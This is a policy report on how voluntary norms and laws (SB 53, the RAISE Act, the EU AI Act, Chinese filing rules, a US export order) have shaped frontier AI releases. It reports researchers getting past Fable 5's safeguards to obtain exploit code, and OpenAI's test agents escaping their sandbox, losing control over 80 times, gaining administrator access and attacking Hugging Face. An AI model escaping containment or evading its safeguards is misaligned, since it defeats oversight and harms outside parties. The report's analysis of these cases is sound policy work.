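| Case | What changed | Had the company stated a norm that required it? | Commercial cost | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full release came almost nine months after the announcement | No, though its charter pointed that way | Very small | Publicity |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | Waiting list for almost six months; blocked requests | No formal threshold | Some, once rivals were available | Limited computing power |
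| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Stricter safeguards from the day of release | Yes | More computing and some extra refusals | Fear of blame for an attack |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Vetted organisations only | No | Some, according to Amodei | Computing cost, publicity, protection from copying |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Public release with broad new classifiers | Only for some of the safeguards | Harmless requests sometimes blocked | A faster launch, protection from copying |

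Norms seem to affect safeguards most reliably. Opus 4 is the only case in which a company followed a specific rule it had written in advance, and the protection lasted after the launch. Safeguards are also the easiest concession for a company, because it can add them and still sell the model.

Norms can also restrict access, but usually not for long. The public waited almost nine months for the full GPT-2, almost six months for open access to DALL-E 2 and nine weeks for a model of the Mythos class. These cases are too few and too different to establish a trend. Restricted access can continue alongside a public release. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three tiers of access, one of which included the Glasswing partners.

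The evidence on timing is weaker. Developers have sometimes waited weeks or months before a general release, but competition can lead them to release sooner, as the reports of shortened testing at OpenAI suggest. GPT-2 is the only case of a long delay with little sign of a technical or commercial reason, and OpenAI had no paying customers to lose at the time.

None of these cases shows a norm leading a company to cancel a model without replacing it with something similar. Mythos Preview comes closest, but a stronger successor was publicly released within months. Companies may have cancelled models without outsiders knowing, since they needn't announce models they abandon. Anthropic's commitment to pause was the promise most likely to lead to a cancellation, but it ended on 24 February 2026, the day staff first got access to Mythos Preview.

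## What do binding rules require of a developer before a release?

AI laws in the United States and the European Union require frontier developers to complete tests and documents by the day they release a model, with penalties afterwards for those that don't comply. None of these laws requires official permission before release. China comes closest to requiring it, but only for services offered to the public in China.

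California, New York and Illinois each require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of the three states specifies how safe a model has to be. Their laws mostly hold a company to its own commitments, so their effect depends largely on what the company commits to and how easily it can change those commitments.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (*Senate Bill 53*, 2025, or SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". The most demanding duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

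The act deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
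- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out hackers who use a model as a closely supervised tool, though such use was part of the danger that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

A large developer needs two documents. The first is a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it reviews these when deciding to deploy a model. The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the act doesn't set the thresholds or specify what should happen when a model crosses one.

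The second is a transparency report, which the developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

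In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety results three weeks late. Doing the same today would probably break the law if the model was above the computing threshold. Calling the release "experimental" would help only if Google could show that it had shared the model mainly for development or evaluation.

SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

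Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. When nobody is hurt and the damage is below the catastrophic level, an incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face would have to meet all three conditions to count.

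The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, including for failing to follow their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the act sets no fine for breaking these rules.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final act omits the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

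The remaining provisions are close to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Its requirements for the framework are somewhat stricter, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

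New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office can write rules that require more reporting or publication, which would let it respond to vague frameworks without waiting for the legislature. The act doesn't clearly give the office power to set a safety standard.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and contains nothing about the model's safety. A company that failed to file for a year would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000, plus its unpaid share of the costs.

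From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish and follow a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The Illinois law, SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same fines as New York and a 72-hour limit for incident reports. It also requires a similar disclosure statement from January 2027.

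The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and whatever else they reasonably need, though the developer may make them read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

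This is a stronger check than the METR reviews described earlier, because Anthropic could have ended those whenever it liked. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act, including its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass. The audit is also annual, so a developer that releases models every few months will release several between audits.

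Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous channel for staff concerns, with monthly updates to the employee, though Davis Wright Tremaine also presents Illinois's channel as an improvement on California's law. SB 53 also lets employees who suffer retaliation sue the company, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. In both states the main protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, though other employees may have rights under general whistleblower laws.

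### The EU's AI Act

The EU requires developers to reduce the risks from their most capable models, whatever their own frameworks say. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could do widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks designed to expose its weaknesses
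- assess and mitigate systemic risks across the EU
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the compliance guide *GPAI models*. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rules but none of the three state laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can designate other models based on, for example, their capabilities or number of users. The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

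Article 55 doesn't say how much risk is too much. Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework and assess its models for four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also agrees to release a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, by criteria it defines itself.

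By the time it releases the model, the signatory must also give the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report justifying its decision. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The code resembles the Seoul commitments, except that officials can examine the company's reasoning.

Companies can refuse to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Meta did in 2025, but they still have to comply with the AI Act. Under Article 55, signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard for the whole bloc. Developers that follow neither the code nor such a standard must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

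These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, access models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The European Commission's strongest power is to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (*Article 93*, European Commission AI Act website). Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply (*Article 101*, same website). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

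A developer doesn't need the Commission's agreement to release a model, and can send its report on the morning of the launch. The Commission can remove an unsafe model from the market. Before doing so, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, while people may already be using the model.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, left these powers in place. It extended deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, but that category concerns particular uses of AI, whereas Articles 93 and 101 deal with general-purpose models. The amendment also made the AI Office solely responsible for systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

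The EU AI Office may have too few people to use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### China's filing before a public launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots for the general public. Providers file through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Because the regulator can ask for changes or reject the filing, the process works much like an approval.

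Unlike the American and European laws, the Chinese system has numerical pass marks. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee tells providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They then test the model on at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The last test discourages providers from passing the others with a model that refuses almost everything. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

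The tests are precise, but they mostly concern risks other than dangerous capabilities. The document lists 31 risks, with political content first, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A model could pass the tests and still be dangerously good at hacking. The measures also don't apply to a company that offers no generative AI service to the public in mainland China, so they exclude much internal use and many services for foreign customers.

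If existing laws provide no penalty for a breach, the regulator can issue a warning or order the provider to correct the problem. In serious cases it can suspend the service.

### The rules side by side

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | China's interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Providers of public services that could influence opinion |
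| **What must exist before release** | Evaluation and risk mitigation; for code signatories, a framework and a model report | A framework, and a transparency report by the day of release | The same, plus a disclosure statement | The same as New York, with the framework required from 2028 | A security assessment and a filing |
| **Who sets the standard** | The law in general terms; companies set their own risk criteria under the code | The company | The company | The company | The state |
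| **Who checks** | The Commission's AI Office | The attorney general; an emergency office receives reports | The attorney general and a new state office | Independent auditors from 2028, the attorney general and an emergency agency | The internet regulator |
| **Can an official stop the release?** | Not by withholding approval, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | No | Only for lack of a disclosure statement | Only for lack of a disclosure statement | Yes, in practice |
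| **Largest penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws |

The fines look small compared with the value of a head start. In the earlier two-company example, a company that rushed took 70% of the market and gained 15.5% of the market's value by not waiting. In a $10 billion market, that gain would be $1.55 billion. A state fine of $1 million, or even $3 million, would have little effect on the decision to rush.

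The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $210 million if the company's only revenue were the $7 billion from this market. Rushing the release would still leave a large profit. The fine would be much larger for a company such as Google, which earns most of its revenue elsewhere. An order to withdraw the model is a greater threat, because it could take away the company's head start.

### What happens if a company weakens its framework?

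All three state laws let a company loosen its framework before a release. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the justification, and the company can cite competitors' release of similar models as its reason.

Suppose a company's framework requires two months of outside testing. On 1 March the company removes that requirement, and on 2 March it releases a model after one week of tests. It could publish the new framework on 31 March and still meet the publication deadline. The laws don't specify which version binds the company while the old one is still on its website. But the company's transparency report would be due on 2 March and would have to summarise what it had done under its framework, so the change might be hard to hide.

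A company may be able to lower its safeguards without changing the framework it publishes under state law. If the framework contains a clause like OpenAI's about less careful rivals, the company can use that clause and still comply with the framework.

The laws' definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad category that includes all these systems. A company therefore can't claim this exclusion for weapon instructions merely because a competitor's chatbot already gives them out.

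A developer's obligations also depend on which document counts as its framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep one for regulators alongside their older policies. A company can limit what it could be fined for abandoning by making modest promises in the legal document and more ambitious ones elsewhere. An attorney general might argue that the older policy also meets the legal definition of a framework, which covers any documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk.

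The rules on false statements are harder to avoid. In all three states, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that claimed to run a safeguard for everyone, knowing the safeguard was off for some users, would probably break this rule if the claim mattered to catastrophic risk. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company isn't punished for every assessment that turns out wrong.

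In the EU, a company that weakens its framework must still assess and mitigate systemic risk. Under the code, it must also explain the changes to the AI Office. The Commission can then argue that the new safeguards are inadequate, even if the company fully followed its new framework. Under Article 93, if a developer offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk in a particular way, the Commission can make that commitment binding, and the developer can no longer drop it on its own.

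### The logic of "trust but verify"

The best argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is that governments don't yet know enough to write better ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may occur before they act.

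SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies verify their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules. On this view, the law should not yet be judged by whether it sets a safety standard, because it is meant to produce the evidence for one. Singer and colleagues write that the act "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Some of the report's writers have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, including Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services.

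SB 53 does much more to establish trust than to provide verification. It requires no audit and gives no agency a specific power to test a model. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe and justify the cuts where possible and keep the full version for five years. These cuts can remove the most useful evidence, as METR found at Anthropic. Verification in California may therefore depend heavily on employees who come forward. Illinois's auditors and the EU's access to models would fill much of this gap.

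Singer and colleagues also leave several choices to California, including which companies the law should cover. A computing threshold is easy to apply but may miss a dangerous model that took less computing to train. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, though it can only recommend changes. The state also has to decide how to sort through incident reports, and Singer and colleagues want it to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

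The hardest choice is probably how detailed a framework should be. Suppose one company promises ten safety tests for every model and carries out nine, while another promises two and carries out both. Only the first has broken its framework, even though it tested far more. If California enforces detailed promises strictly but accepts vague ones, companies will promise less. A minimum level of detail would reduce this problem, and New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" is a start. A minimum number of tests would reduce it further, but the state would then be deciding how much safety is enough, which SB 53 was designed to leave to companies for now.

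## Have binding rules changed releases?

A rule can make a developer publish more documents, release a model later or release a safer one, and people often mistake evidence of one effect for evidence of another. A company might publish a longer report without changing the model or its release date, or it might wait three months for legal advice and then release the same model. As with voluntary norms, each effect has to be judged against what the company would have done without the rule.

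### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The clearest effect on a release came from a US Commerce Department order that no AI law provided for. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the department told the company it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its partner version, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

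The order took the form of an "is-informed letter", which privately notifies a company that certain exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The order was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

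The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same code. The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time, so outsiders had only Anthropic's side of the technical argument.

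Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department ended the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company had also promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them promptly of significant bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic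 to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

The order almost certainly caused the interruption. Anthropic had just launched its best public model, publicly objected to withdrawing it, and restored it the day after the order ended. It is much less clear that the order made the model safer. Anthropic would probably have fixed a reported bypass anyway, though perhaps more slowly or with fewer false alarms. If the company is right about the weaker models, blocking this technique in Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access to it for at least two weeks.

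#### Did the government have the authority?

The Commerce Department claimed two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

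Both are open to doubt. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners.

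An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were worried about the government's willingness to intervene. Because the order lasted only 18 days, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for officials to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this power should be exercised through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later said the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers.

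#### Does such an order reward caution?

An unannounced order after release gives a company little reason to be careful beforehand, unless careful companies are much less likely to receive one. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The US and UK governments helped test those safeguards. Anthropic still received the order, over a narrow bypass of a kind that it believes every developer's safeguards allow.

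The effect of a possible order depends on how much more likely it is after a rushed release than after a careful one. In the two-company example, a company gains 15.5 by rushing. Suppose an order would reduce its payoff by 20. If the chance of an order is 50% after a rushed release and 40% after a careful one, caution reduces the company's expected loss by only 2, so it still rushes. If the chances are 90% and 10%, caution reduces the expected loss by 16, which is just enough to make waiting worthwhile. Without a published standard, a company can't know which of these situations it is in.

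The order may still have made another developer more willing to consult officials. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It did so at the government's request and called the restriction a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown. Mayer Brown doesn't name the company, but the German broadcaster DW identifies it as OpenAI.

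This was only a request, but the government had shown two weeks earlier what it could do to a company's new model. OpenAI had previously restricted only the security versions of its models, so limiting the launch of the main model was a change. GPT-5.6 may also have been better at hacking than its predecessors, which would have given OpenAI its own reason to agree.

### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 has probably affected developers' documents more than anything else, but even that effect is smaller than it looks. The legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks, in a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and compliance cases. In February 2026, a month after the act took effect, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described publishing the results of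 pre-release tests as common practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while the most ambitious bills failed.

SB 53 is more likely to have changed the behaviour of companies that used to publish safety documentation late, as xAI did with Grok 4, or disclose little. Such documentation had become the norm by September 2026, which is consistent with the law having worked. But the EU's code of practice required similar reports from its signatories over the same period, so the change can't all be attributed to SB 53.

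#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a company had violated the act by breaking its own framework came in February 2026. That month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

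OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such ability. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

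OpenAI explained its interpretation of the framework in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, without revising the framework first. If California accepts this, a company can decide what an unclear promise means on the day it releases a model. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public, and the act did not visibly delay GPT-5.3-Codex or add a safeguard to it.

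Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the act demands so little. One could also see the dispute as a modest success for the act. OpenAI had to defend its reading of its own framework in public and faced a possible fine if it was wrong. It also has a reason to write the next version more clearly, though a clearer version may not be stricter.

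#### Incidents that the public can't count

Outsiders cannot judge how well the act's incident reporting works because developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. The office's annual summaries, which will combine and anonymise the reports, start only in 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

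OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident of the year, under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that it did not, partly because the act excludes the kind of test that OpenAI was running.

That reason is arguable, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not trying to provoke deception. But the breach would still have to meet the act's other conditions. The public learned of the breach from Hugging Face, which announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI disclosed its role days later.

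OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work wasn't finished.

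### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

California's main public action against OpenAI relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its heading. An unfair competition claim can also rest on a breach of another law, so the case could still involve SB 53.

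California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. According to the state, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to key OpenAI systems, including one that stores passwords (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

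The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. In the Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over something every major AI lab had identified. No court has tested either account yet.

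California was not the first to sue:

- **29 September.** Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the breach, as reported by Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. It relies on the state's computer crime law and on a separate law, in force since January, under which a developer can't defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).
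- **12 November.** Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts from the Hugging Face breach but also lists incidents involving Anthropic's models. The groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

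Fifteen states have jointly demanded an explanation from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The penalty in California's case depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each one. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, far less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading its users, and California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. A million such communications would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits and is seeking an injunction, which could change how the company tests its next models.

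OpenAI had made its first changes after the breach, including pausing work on Astra, by late August, so none of these suits can have caused them. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fear of being sued may have contributed to the changes, but so may embarrassment, official inquiries or alarm at what the models had done. The episode is better evidence that a serious accident can slow a company down than that any particular law can.

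Liability may influence later releases. Duball noted that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that expects such claims has a reason to prevent accidents. But if the claims are unpredictable, it may not know which precautions would protect it, a problem the June order also had.

### Delayed releases in the European Union

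Companies have often launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere. These are some of the best-documented cases from 2023 to 2025:

| Product | What happened | Reason | Area of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | An order from Italy's data protection authority | Privacy |
| Google's Bard | EU launch slipped from June to July 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information | Privacy |
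| Meta AI, an assistant | Meta paused its EU launch in June 2024 and offered a limited version in March 2025 | The Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta withheld them from the EU in 2024 | Meta called European regulation unpredictable | Mainly privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Apple objected to rules on working with rivals' products | Competition |
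| OpenAI's Sora, a video generator | Reached the EU in February 2025, over two months after its first release | OpenAI named no specific law | Unclear |

A company's explanation for a delay isn't always reliable, since blaming a law can be a way of lobbying against it. The Mac release supports Apple's claim that competition rules delayed Apple Intelligence on European iPhones. The rules applied to the iPhone but not to the Mac, and Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac, in American English, from October 2024. But the update that brought the features to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so Apple may have needed some of the extra time to add languages.

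EU law may not explain every delayed release in Europe. OpenAI launched Sora late in the EU, but also in the United Kingdom, which had left the EU and had no equivalent of the AI Act. Privacy law may still have been a factor, since Britain's is similar to the EU's.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they can't have directly blocked any of these six products. But a company could have delayed a product in anticipation of them, and Meta's complaint was broad enough to include the act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examines how the act has affected developers on Hugging Face, predicts a reaction only once the relevant duties apply. Those duties include technical documentation and a public summary of the training data, so the act's most direct effect should be on what companies document.

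Some of the delays brought improvements. Before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI added an age check and a way for Europeans to object to its use of their data for training. These changes protected privacy and children but had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. The delays in the table therefore show that regulators can change a launch date, but they are poor evidence that regulation makes frontier models less dangerous.

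### Approvals in China

China's filing system delayed at least the first generation of public chatbots. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, 168 days later and about two weeks after the new rules took effect. Several competitors, including SenseTime and Zhipu AI, opened theirs to the public the same day. Baidu might have needed some of those months to improve its product, but several companies are unlikely to have finished on the same day by chance, so they were almost certainly waiting for approval.

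The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The approval requirement has therefore not amounted to a ban, but these figures leave out how long companies waited, how many gave up and what they changed to get approved. The requirement may not delay a company that prepares its filing while it finishes the model.

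Approval can also delay a product for reasons unrelated to its safety. Apple planned to offer its AI features in China with help from Alibaba, and the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the regulator had held up their application amid the trade dispute with the United States.

China's tests have probably made chatbots refuse more of the content the state prohibits, since a service has to pass the tests to launch. Whether that makes a chatbot safer depends partly on one's view of the prohibitions. The tests mostly don't cover dangerous capabilities, so a long wait for approval doesn't mean that anyone has checked whether the model can help with a cyberattack.

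### More documents, later releases or safer models?

| Rule | More documents? | Later or narrower releases? | Safer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export control order | Not its purpose | Yes, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; probably for GPT-5.6 | One stronger safeguard, of disputed value |
| California's SB 53 | Probably, mainly from companies that used to publish less | No clear case | No direct evidence |
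| EU privacy and competition law | Some privacy notices | Yes, by weeks or months | Better privacy in some cases |
| EU AI Act | Yes, as a direct requirement | No well-documented case | No direct evidence |
| China's filing system | Yes, mostly for officials | Yes, in 2023 | More refusals of prohibited content |

The rules may have affected safety despite the lack of direct evidence. A prevented accident leaves no record, and few serious accidents have occurred under any system. Researchers could compare how easily testers get past the safeguards of similar models released before and after a rule took effect. That would require companies to run the same tests in the same way, which they mostly don't. Safeguards also improve for other reasons, so researchers would need to compare companies that a rule covered with similar ones that it didn't. This is difficult when the same few developers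 sell their models in California and the EU.

Documents can still contribute to safety indirectly. The Midas Project could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a report on the model. But the challenge came after people had started using the model, and outsiders could only compare what OpenAI had promised with what it chose to report.

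## What happened in other industries that relied on promises?

The record of AI companies' promises covers only a few companies over about three years, which is too little evidence to separate the effect of a promise from everything else that changed. Other industries made similar promises decades ago, and researchers have since measured what happened to pollution, accidents and safety.

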